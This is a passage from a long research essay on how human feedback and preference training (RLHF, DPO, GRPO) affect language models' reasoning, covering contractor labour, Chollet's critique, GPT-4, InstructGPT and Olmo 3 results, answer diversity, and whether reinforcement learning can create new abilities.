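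The people who do this work have changed since 2022. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI did not screen them for subject knowledge. By 2025 the business had grown large enough for Meta to make a $15 billion deal with Scale AI, one of the firms OpenAI had used to hire those contractors. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, a podcast interview with Manu Sharma of the rival supplier Labelbox, describes other developers hurrying to secure their own training data after Scale's chief executive left for Meta. Sharma has reason to stress the importance of such data because he sells it, but Meta's spending is stronger evidence that developers value it.

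Cox (2026), in the 404 Media article *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, draws on internal documents to describe hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. The instructions ask for accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also train the model to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were a person. Nobody could write a formula for these judgements. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

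Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported, citing another internal document, that OpenAI's various projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the people Cox interviewed had worked for Mercor, a supplier that says it hires experts for "their expertise and judgement".

However, a model doesn't always learn from an expert's training. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist named Osborne who checks AI-generated videos for clarity and surreal-looking errors, and feels that the job uses none of his journalism skills. Khaleda Khan became a trainer for xAI's chatbot Grok after months of looking for entry-level media work. A contractor's profession is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning how experts reason.

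Some of the ratings that developers pay people to do are done by AI. Contractors told Cox that people lose these jobs for using AI, and one said that it happens all the time. Another, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of the harm a saboteur can do. Suppose careful raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 73% of the time, a gap of one point in score. If one rater in ten reverses the choice a careful rater would make, the correct answer wins 68% of the time and the gap shrinks to a little under 0.8. The correct answer still scores higher, so the saboteur was probably right to doubt that the sabotage made much difference. Raters who all rely on the same AI model are a bigger worry, because they will tend to make the same mistakes, which collecting more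 of their ratings won't average out.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet thinks that all this labour makes language models look more capable than they are. In his August 2024 keynote at the AGI-24 conference, *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction*, he listed some simple failures. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the trick question in which both weights are equal. Models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, but only for shifts that are common in online examples. (Chollet's example of an uncommon shift, 13, is in fact a common one, since people have long used it to hide spoilers.) He said human feedback had already fixed the steel question, but only as a special case.

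He doesn't number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Developers look at what users have asked, find where models fail, and pay people to produce new data there.
2. Each correction fixes that question and its near copies. If someone changes the wording, the names or the numbers, the failure comes back.
3. Progress in a weak area therefore depends on how much human work goes into it.
4. So when a model gets such questions right, the reasoning is the people's and not the model's.

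Chollet estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 people work full time creating annotated data, and compared the process to whack-a-mole. His argument rests on a distinction between skill and intelligence. Skill is like a road network, which connects only the places its builders had in mind, while intelligence is like a road-building company, which can connect new places as the need arises. On this view, patching a model gives it a few more skills, but the intelligence that produces them is that of the human contractors.

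### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is partly right. Developers learn from what users ask, as Project Lily shows, and Ouyang and colleagues proposed collecting more prompts with false premises because InstructGPT handled them badly. But much of the human work has other purposes. Project Lily's raters judge warmth and flattery as well as accuracy, and InstructGPT's contractors generally skipped questions that they lacked the expertise to judge. Chollet also offered no evidence that RLHF in particular had fixed the steel question. Once people had mocked the mistake online, later models could have learned the right answer in pretraining.

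The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that a correction fixes only near copies. Such narrow corrections can't explain everything a chatbot does well. If 20,000 people, the middle of Chollet's range, each made a judgement every five minutes for 2,000 hours a year, they would make 480 million judgements a year. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, according to Cox. If each of them asked one question a week, they would ask about 47 billion a year, or roughly a hundred for every judgement. Raters can deal with popular questions one at a time, but whatever else a model gets right has to come from its other training or from corrections that also improve its answers to different questions.

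InstructGPT's answers to prompts in French and about code showed that some corrections do spread. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how well the model handled such prompts, though, and they hand-picked the examples. They also noticed that it often replied in English to prompts in other languages. More importantly, the habit that spread was doing what the user asks. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, so the example is evidence against the second premise for instruction-following but not for multi-step problems.

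On multi-step problems, much of the evidence at the time supported Chollet. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, collects experiments in which small changes to a test sharply lowered a model's score. GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a set of publicly available physics questions, but only 26% of new ones generated by researchers. ChatGPT's performance on arithmetic problems fell by 70% when the prompt included irrelevant information. Fodor compares using benchmarks in training to coaching someone for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse guide to how they will do at other tasks. These results are good evidence that models up to 2024 were brittle, but weaker evidence about the cause, since a model can memorise public questions during pretraining, without raters.

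Unreliability could produce some of the same failures. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, reports that the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken suggested models fail at long tasks simply because errors accumulate. By the same arithmetic that Wang and colleagues used, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete fifteen steps without a mistake only 46% of the time. Patching individual questions would be a slow way to make a model more reliable.

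The essay's author was unsure who was right, but doubted that RLHF would help with fundamental reasoning problems. Much of the doubt about models came from puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Language models did badly on these, and solved almost none when researchers disguised the puzzles by replacing ordinary words with strange ones. The author points out that some of the disguised versions would have baffled people too. OpenAI's o1-preview then did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and the author added a note saying that this should shift opinion significantly towards the view that language models are capable of general reasoning.

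Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, examines whether progress depends on people correcting known failures. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a pattern, and the solver has to work out the rule. Every puzzle is different, so a contractor's correction to one answer should help little with the next. According to the August talk, most leading models scored between 5% and 9% and Claude 3.5 scored 21%, while each of the two people who checked the puzzles solved 97% or 98% of them.

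Four months later, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%, and 87% with more computing power. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote, in a comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. This was a substantial concession. In August, Chollet had said that a score on his test might come from either memorised patterns or a kernel of real reasoning, and that only the second could grow into something general. Correcting individual questions can't easily explain such a large jump in a few months.

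The concession had limits, because developers could practise on the public ARC-AGI puzzles even if the test used others. In early 2025, o3 solved only about 4% of the puzzles in a partial test on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, so its earlier success had not carried over. That result is several model generations old and doesn't establish what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Problems that no rater had solved

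Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A student who learns algebra from corrected homework owes the skill to a teacher, but if the student then solves problems the teacher has never solved, nobody would say the teacher is doing the reasoning. The relevant evidence is how the model does on problems for which people haven't supplied the answer, and for mathematics and physics the evidence from 2026 is strong.

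*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could solve 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics on their own. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found the errors in the human solutions.

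Those corrected solutions are the detail hardest to reconcile with Chollet's conclusion, because a model that could only reproduce what people had worked out for it could not be right where they were wrong. However, an unpublished problem can still resemble published ones, and the score depends on final answers, not the steps behind them. Fodor had made the same complaint about FrontierMath, an earlier set of new mathematics problems with numerical answers. He thought a model might succeed on them through superficial rules of thumb.

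A proof in Lean meets that complaint, because a computer checks every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later.

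The communities had to rule out several ways in which such a proof could mislead. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared mathematics library on which the proof builds. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement and not an easier lookalike. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the logic. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the source has 175,187 modules and that Lean's own checker went through every one without rejecting any.

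No contractor could have fixed this failure by supplying the correct answer, because nobody had one. The model also couldn't have guessed the answer, as it might have if the answer were a number. The choice of problem matters too. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a reaction included in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that people had named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, whereas with earlier successes one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

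According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof is not a clean test of what the model can do alone. The physics calculations come closer because the agents worked autonomously, although nobody checked their reasoning as strictly. Together, the two results make it very hard to argue that the reasoning in a late-2026 model's answers always belongs to the people who trained it. They don't show that this reasoning came from human feedback rather than some other stage of training.

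### People who build the exercises

A stronger version of Chollet's argument is consistent with these results. People also build the practice tasks on which models learn to reason and the programs that check the answers. Alpöge's proof, for example, depends on Mathlib, much of which mathematicians wrote. If developers need human labour to extend a model into each new field, contractors may only have moved from correcting answers to designing exercises.

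Paying people to produce examples for reinforcement learning could cost far more than the computing. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* gives the example of a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, trained on about 140,000 reinforcement learning examples. If a person had produced each one for $100, they would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing for that stage. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns English questions into database queries, 600 annotations would have cost about $60,000, against $360 for computing.

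Both comparisons depend on the assumed price of $100 an example. The MiniMax data would cost the same as the computing if each example cost about $3.60, and the database queries would if each cost 60 cents. Developers can also get examples from other models for much less than they would pay a person. The estimates show that human work could be the main expense in teaching a model to reason, but they aren't records of what anyone paid.

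An exercise gives a model much less than a correction does, whatever it costs to produce. It contains a question and a test of success, and the model still has to find the solution. People supplied the goal for Hopper's backflip in the same sense, but Hopper still had to learn how to do it. The writer of an exercise may know a solution, but the training doesn't require showing it to the model. For the Riemann hypothesis, no solution existed to include in an exercise. So even the stronger version of the argument doesn't show that the reasoning is really the humans'. It does raise a separate doubt about how far a model's reasoning extends beyond the subjects for which people have built exercises.

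That doubt fits Chollet's definition of intelligence better than the argument about patches did. In the 2024 talk he measured intelligence partly by how little data a system needs to learn a new skill. A model that needs 140,000 exercises to learn a skill that a student learns from a few dozen would score poorly, however well it then reasons.

Researchers disagree about whether this demand for data will last. *A Stargate for Data* forecasts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, mainly because much of what people know about their work exists only in their heads or inside organisations, and a more efficient algorithm can't learn from what nobody has recorded. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take huge amounts of data, perhaps millions of worked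 examples for every job. But it expects AI systems to help invent methods that need far less. This prediction depends on progress that hasn't happened yet, and which *A Stargate for Data* assumes will stay slow.

Even very efficient learning would leave some work for raters. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes the proof and the dose in the medical answer. But the only way to test the joke, or how best to talk to a frightened parent, is to ask people.

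## What happens to reasoning scores after human feedback training

Raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful and well written, so any effect on reasoning is a by-product. Researchers can measure that effect by giving a model the same test before and after training. Published results include no change, clear losses and large gains, partly because researchers have compared different things.

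### GPT-4's exam results

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4's base model and the same model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, ranging from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, to three theory papers for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF doesn't significantly affect it.

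Individual scores moved much more than the average. Thirteen rose and fifteen fell. The table gives the LSAT and the six mathematics tests.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
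| AP Statistics | 40 | 60.0% | 62.5% | +1 |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 28.0% | 24.0% | −1 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |

A ten-point gain on the GRE is a difference of four questions out of 40, which chance could produce. If the two models disagree on ten questions and a coin flip decides which model gets each of those right, one model will lead by four or more about a third of the time.

Pooling the mathematics tests gives a steadier result. Together they contain 233 questions, and each model answered 142 correctly. This tie is better evidence about reasoning than the overall average, which weights a wine exam the same as calculus, but it doesn't rule out a modest change. If the models disagreed on a fifth of the questions, a tie would still be compatible with a true difference of five percentage points in either direction.

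Each prompt began with worked questions from a similar exam, with explanations and answer letters, and both models wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. The examples showed the base model what a proper answer looked like, so the RLHF model gained little from having already learned this.

OpenAI left out the free-response questions, on which a student has to show the steps, because its way of posing them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. A multiple-choice answer can be right by luck, and a single answer per question isn't enough to estimate pass@k. OpenAI also kept its training data and most of its method secret, so outsiders can't tell whether raters compared any mathematical answers, or how much supervised fine-tuning contributed. The base model was already well prepared because its pretraining data included part of the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, two collections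 of maths problems.

RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI tested this on part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probability the model assigned to each answer letter as its confidence. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after training.

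The formula for the optimal policy suggests how this could happen without any change in the exam score. Suppose the base model gives its top answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, and the top answer is right in 60% of such cases. If the top answer's reward is one point higher and β is 1, training raises its probability to 80%. The model still picks the same answers and gets 60% of them right, but it has become overconfident. OpenAI didn't establish the cause, so this is only a possible mechanism. Whatever the cause, a user who checks only the model's low-confidence answers will miss more mistakes than before.

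### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on their contractors' preferences lowered the scores of InstructGPT, an earlier and weaker model, on several public benchmarks. They call this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance on other tasks that a developer accepts in return for better behaviour. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use models that are more capable but less well behaved.

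The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, whose prompts included example questions and answers. Each test uses a different measure, but all run from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
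| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

DROP comes closest to testing reasoning. In one example, a passage lists the share of a city's population in each age group, and the model has to find these figures and rank them to identify the second-largest group.

DROP scores a reply by how much its words overlap with a short target answer, here "25 to 44". On a simple count of shared words, the correct reply "The second largest group was 25 to 44" earns only about 55 out of 100. A model that has learned to answer in full sentences, which customers tend to like, can therefore lose marks without reasoning any worse.

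The results without examples in the prompt suggest that this accounts for some of the tax. GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, and the model trained only on contractors' demonstrations scored 15.8. The gap disappeared when the prompt contained examples. A few examples can't teach a model to put numbers in order, so the fine-tuned model probably still had that skill but had become less likely to give bare answers. After reinforcement learning, examples no longer closed the gap. The model may have lost some ability, or it may have become worse at copying a format. The comparison between the middle columns is also slightly inexact, because reinforcement learning began from a different fine-tuned model, which was trained with fewer passes through the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.

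Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the losses by continuing to train on ordinary text. For every answer used in reinforcement learning, they added eight examples from GPT-3's original training data and trained the model to predict them. This restored the SQuAD score, raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP and on translation. Contractors liked the model's answers about as much as before.

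The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point. When they raised β to 100 times its usual value on their smallest model, reward fell sharply, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. One likely reason is that the penalty acts only on answers to the training prompts, which were customers' requests and less varied than ordinary text, so it does nothing directly to preserve how the model handles a reading test.

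The choice of comparisons also affects how a model reasons. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model in two separate DPO runs with matched settings. One run used tasks that leaned towards short, direct calculations, and the other used tasks that leaned towards problems needing several steps. The two runs produced different problem-solving habits. The researchers then split each run's changes to the network into a few dominant directions and a remainder, and swapped these parts between the runs. The hybrid models behaved most like whichever run had supplied the dominant part. Because the preference data was synthetic, the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from human raters. But it makes it plausible that comparisons on short, easy requests would leave a model with habits unsuited to long problems.

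### Scores after each stage of Olmo 3

The GPT-4 comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of whatever else OpenAI did after pretraining. Researchers can separate them in open models if the makers publish every stage. The Allen Institute for AI did this for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer more directly. Both kinds went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning that relied largely on automatic checks.

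The table shows scores immediately before and after the DPO stage. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers, and OMEGA is another set of mathematics problems. HumanEval+ applies stricter tests to the programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand for Codex, and LiveCodeBench is another coding test.

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
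|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 → 40.5 | 43.1 → 45.2 | 14.4 → 22.8 | 15.5 → 33.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 → 91.4 | 90.0 → 91.6 | 69.8 → 72.9 | 80.8 → 85.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 |

Most scores rose, some a great deal. In each of the Think models' pairs, the preferred answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, so no person chose between them. This pairing was designed to show a difference in reasoning. About a fifth of the prompts were mathematics or code. The Instruct models' data followed the same approach and added pairs judged by AI. The table is therefore good evidence that training on comparisons can raise reasoning scores, but very weak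 evidence that training on human opinions about helpfulness would do the same.

The largest gains may also include some recovery of ability lost earlier in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, point out that the 7B Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model. Its developers then fine-tuned it on examples without the written reasoning, and its AIME 2025 score fell from 57.6 to 7.2. DPO raised the score to 20.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 32.5. The model was regaining part of what it had lost, so its 13-point gain from DPO is weak evidence of new ability.

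*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a less favorable result for preference training on a different kind of test, which measures how well Olmo 3 distinguishes coherent descriptions of an analysis from incoherent ones. The score fell from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.39 after DPO, the preference stage, then rose to 0.61 by the end of reinforcement learning. The accompanying text describes a steady improvement despite the drop after DPO. The model wasn't very good at telling made-up statistics from real ones at any stage.

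These scores also give some evidence about whether teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it reason worse, which is one form of the alignment tax. About 6% of the Think models' preference prompts concerned safety. In the 32B Think model, DPO raised the safety score by half a point and the AIME score by 4.5 points. A longer run of reinforcement learning later raised safety from 68.8 to 83.6 and AIME 2025 from 72.5 to 78.1. GPT-4's RLHF also included extra safety prompts, and its exam average held steady. None of these results isolates safety training, so it may have lowered reasoning scores, but by no more than the rest of the training raised them.

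### What could explain a higher score

Ettinger and colleagues claim that their preference stage lets the model solve reasoning problems it couldn't solve before, rather than only making it succeed more often on those it already could. This is a strong claim, and one has to consider more ordinary explanations before accepting it.

Better formatting is the easiest explanation to dismiss for the Think models' gains. Before DPO, they already scored about 95% on MATH, where a program has to find the final answer in the text, so they could already format answers correctly. Better instruction-following doesn't account for the gains either. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, the 7B Think model's score dropped from 77.9 to 75.9 while its AIME score rose by five points. The 7B Instruct model's IFEval score barely changed, from 81.7 to 82.0, while its AIME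 score nearly tripled.

Chance is not a good explanation either. The AIME scores average 32 attempts at each problem, and Ettinger and colleagues report that scores on the 2024 edition typically varied by only about half a point between runs. But the test has only 30 problems, so a five-point gain means solving an average of one and a half more problems each time through the test, and the gain might differ on another year's problems.

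Longer answers are harder to rule out as an explanation, especially for the Instruct models. Karouzos and colleagues showed how much written working matters by making the 7B Think model answer without reasoning first. Its accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the bakery one, and by 32% on geometry problems, although its parameters were unchanged. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the model had not been trained to answer this way. Still, an Instruct model that learned from its preference pairs to write out a few more steps could gain many points on AIME without getting better at any individual step. However, its developers selected preference pairs to encourage concise answers. Comparing scores at equal answer length would show whether length explains the gains.

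The Allen Institute team's best evidence also comes from repeated sampling. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the 7B Think model had a higher pass@k after DPO than before it, at every number of tries they tested up to 32. If DPO had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, the two versions' scores should have converged as the number of tries increased. But 32 tries is a small number, and the earlier version might have solved more of the problems with more tries.

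Some of the test problems may also have appeared in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 post-training data for word sequences from 15 benchmarks. They found negligible overlap for nine, including GSM8K, but between 7% and 30% for a group that included HumanEval and the algebra and geometry sections of MATH. Ettinger and colleagues had filtered their data for such matches using a looser rule. A gain on HumanEval+ or MATH is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than the same gain on a test whose problems were not in the training data.

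### Fewer different answers

A model that gives one good answer more often usually gives others less often. To measure this, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7B Olmo 3 models at every stage of training. They used a separate network to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning, and averaged the results over 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, code and mathematics.

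The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning. DPO had little variety left to remove and took away only another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored about as much. The Instruct model lost 38% during fine-tuning, 23% during DPO and 5% during reinforcement learning. Both models ended with a little over a third of the original variety. The same algorithm removed very different amounts of variety depending on what came before it, whereas earlier researchers had tended to blame one algorithm or another. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think model's early loss to its fine-tuning examples, which came from two other models.

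Mathematics is a partial exception. On GSM8K, DPO slightly increased the variety of the Instruct model's answers, but the later reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety.

On the school word problems in GSM8K, post-training as a whole raised the score with one try from 56% for the base model to 93% for the finished Think model. With 16 tries, every model in the study scored between 94% and 97%. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems some of the time, so post-training mainly elicited an existing ability by making it reliable.

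Lost variety also makes it less useful to sample many solutions and take the most common answer. Suppose a model attempts the bakery problem 16 times, getting the correct total of $36 seven times and various wrong totals the other nine. The most common answer is $36, even though most attempts were wrong. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because 16 nearly identical answers contain hardly more information than one. It even lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, because the models' most common answer tended to be the misconception.

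Some of the lost variety was among incorrect answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct answers alone. Roughly 60% of the decline remained on the mathematics tests, which means the models had also come to express correct solutions in fewer ways, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval. The researchers removed the Think models' long reasoning and compared only final answers, so the reasoning behind those answers may still have varied.

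A loss of variety in a model's answers can even reverse its ranking against another model when both get more tries. On HumanEval, the finished Think model beat the Instruct model with one try (pass@1), by 87.7% to 81.2%, but the Instruct model was ahead with 16 tries (pass@16), by 98.2% to 95.7%.

### A fair test

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ordinary human preferences on reasoning. OpenAI used human feedback but didn't test the preference stage separately. Ouyang and colleagues came close to doing so, but chose benchmarks that penalise chatty answers. The Olmo 3 team did isolate the preference stage, but used no human judgements to build the preference pairs for the Think models.

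A better experiment would make four copies of one fine-tuned model. The first gets no further training. The second trains on human comparisons of answers to everyday requests, excluding mathematics and code, so that any gain in reasoning has to come from general preferences. The third trains on the same answers with the raters' choices randomly swapped. If it improves as much as the second, the improvement came from seeing the answers or from further training in general, not from the raters' judgement. The fourth learns to imitate the preferred answers without seeing the rejected ones, which would show whether the comparison adds anything.

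The experimenters should then test every copy on the same new problems under the same conditions. Worked examples in the prompt, as in OpenAI's exams, would show each copy the expected format, and the marking program should accept a correct total whether it stands alone or in a sentence. The copies should also have the same length limit. Since some may use more of it than others, the experimenters should report accuracy at several limits. If the advantage disappears when answers are equally long, training raised scores by teaching the model to write more.

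If two copies of a model answer each problem once and disagree on a fifth of them, distinguishing a three-point difference in their scores from chance takes about 900 problems. That is nearly four times as many as in GPT-4's six mathematics tests combined.

The experimenters should report both pass@1 and pass@k, with k in the hundreds or thousands, and read a sample of the successful solutions to catch lucky guesses. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison even, although the base model's makers recommend 1.0. At a low temperature, the untrained copy may miss solutions that it would sometimes find at a higher one. The experimenters should therefore test each copy at several temperatures and judge it by its best result. Only a rise in pass@k that persists at a thousand tries would suggest that the preferences supplied something the starting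 model lacked.

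## Whether changing probabilities can create a new ability

Whether RLHF can give a model a new ability depends on how ability is defined. Some researchers argue that the mathematics of RLHF makes this impossible. Their argument is valid, but it relies on an odd definition of ability. Under a more sensible definition, the question is about sampling, and experiments can address it.

### The ceiling argument

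Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, state the argument as a corollary. It has four steps:

1. At its optimum, RLHF multiplies the starting probability of every answer by a positive number that depends on the reward.
2. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so an answer that the starting model could never give stays impossible.
3. A model has the capacity to answer a question correctly only if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero.
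4. RLHF therefore can't give a model a capacity that the starting model lacked.

The multiplication comes from the formula for the optimal policy. Lv and colleagues derive this formula by treating the answers that raters prefer as if an improved version of the starting model had written them. The improved version only changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already produce, so a policy that imitates it perfectly can't produce any others. They conclude that RLHF amplifies the reasoning patterns a model already has and creates no new ones. Their conclusion rests on a logical argument, whereas the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, rests on experiments.

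The definition of capacity above is too broad, because even an untrained network meets it. A language model computes each token's probability by taking an exponential, which is never zero, so every text short enough for the model to write has a probability above zero. An untrained network that gives each of 100,000 tokens an equal chance will write a particular 20-token solution to the bakery problem with a probability of one in 10^100. By the definition, this network already has the capacity to solve the bakery problem and every other problem whose solution it has room to write, so pretraining would add no capacity either. The corollary is true, but it applies equally to every way of training a language model, so it gives no reason to expect less of RLHF than of pretraining.

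Sampling software can set a token's probability to exactly zero. Several of the experiments below use top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token will never appear, however many samples a researcher takes. But the zero comes from the sampling setting, and training can raise the token's probability enough for it to be kept.

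The formula also doesn't limit how much the probability of a rare answer can increase. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward one point higher than all the others. Its probability at the optimum is one half when β is about 0.07, and Ouyang and colleagues set β lower, at 0.02, for InstructGPT. In theory, RLHF could therefore make a one-in-a-million solution the model's usual answer, but in practice the model has to produce that solution during training first.

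### Solutions that training never samples

A better version of the argument is that some solutions are too rare for the policy to sample, rather than impossible. A solution that the policy never samples earns no reward, so training can't make it common.

If a solution has probability p, the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The table shows the chance of finding it at least once.

| Probability of the solution | 8 samples | 256 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
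|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 23% | 99.995% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 1% | 9.5% |

A solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance per sample will almost always appear in ten thousand samples, but one with a one-in-a-million chance will be missing from a hundred thousand samples about 90% of the time. Training therefore has plenty of chances to reinforce the first solution and almost none to reinforce the second.

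Training runs sample far fewer answers per problem than the right-hand columns of the table show. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and checked its answers automatically. Each step used 128 problems with eight answers each, so 450 steps produced about 230 answers per problem. If the policy had not changed during training, a solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance per answer would have appeared on about a fifth of the problems that had one, and a solution with a one-in-a-million chance on about one in 4,300.

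*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens on the remaining problems. Many recent runs use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, determines how much training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If one of eight answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.125, so the correct answer gets a value of about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

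### Reaching a rare solution in stages

The table assumes that a solution's probability stays the same until training samples it. In real training, that probability can change before then, because training proceeds in rounds and because a network uses the same parameters for every problem.

Suppose a solution needs an unusual opening, which the model writes once in a thousand tries, and then a careful finish, which it also manages once in a thousand. The full solution then has a probability of one in a million. If the same opening quickly leads to success on some easier problems, rewards on those problems will make it common. The probability of the full solution then rises to nearly one in a thousand, and further training has a realistic chance of sampling it.

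Developers can also relax the KL penalty's constraint by using the latest policy as the new starting model in each round. The multipliers in the formula then compound, so a factor of 20 in each of five rounds comes to 3.2 million. Some drop the penalty altogether, as Yue and colleagues did.

Shared parameters are a stronger objection to the argument, because rewards for one problem also change the answers to others. If steps are independent, as in Wang and colleagues' calculation, a model that gets each step right 6.3% of the time solves a five-step problem about once in a million tries. A one-step problem of the same kind is much easier to learn from, because the model solves it about once in 16 tries. If training on one-step problems raises the success rate per step to 50%, the model solves the five-step problem 3.1% of the time, about 30,000 times as often as before, even though training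 never sampled a correct solution to it.

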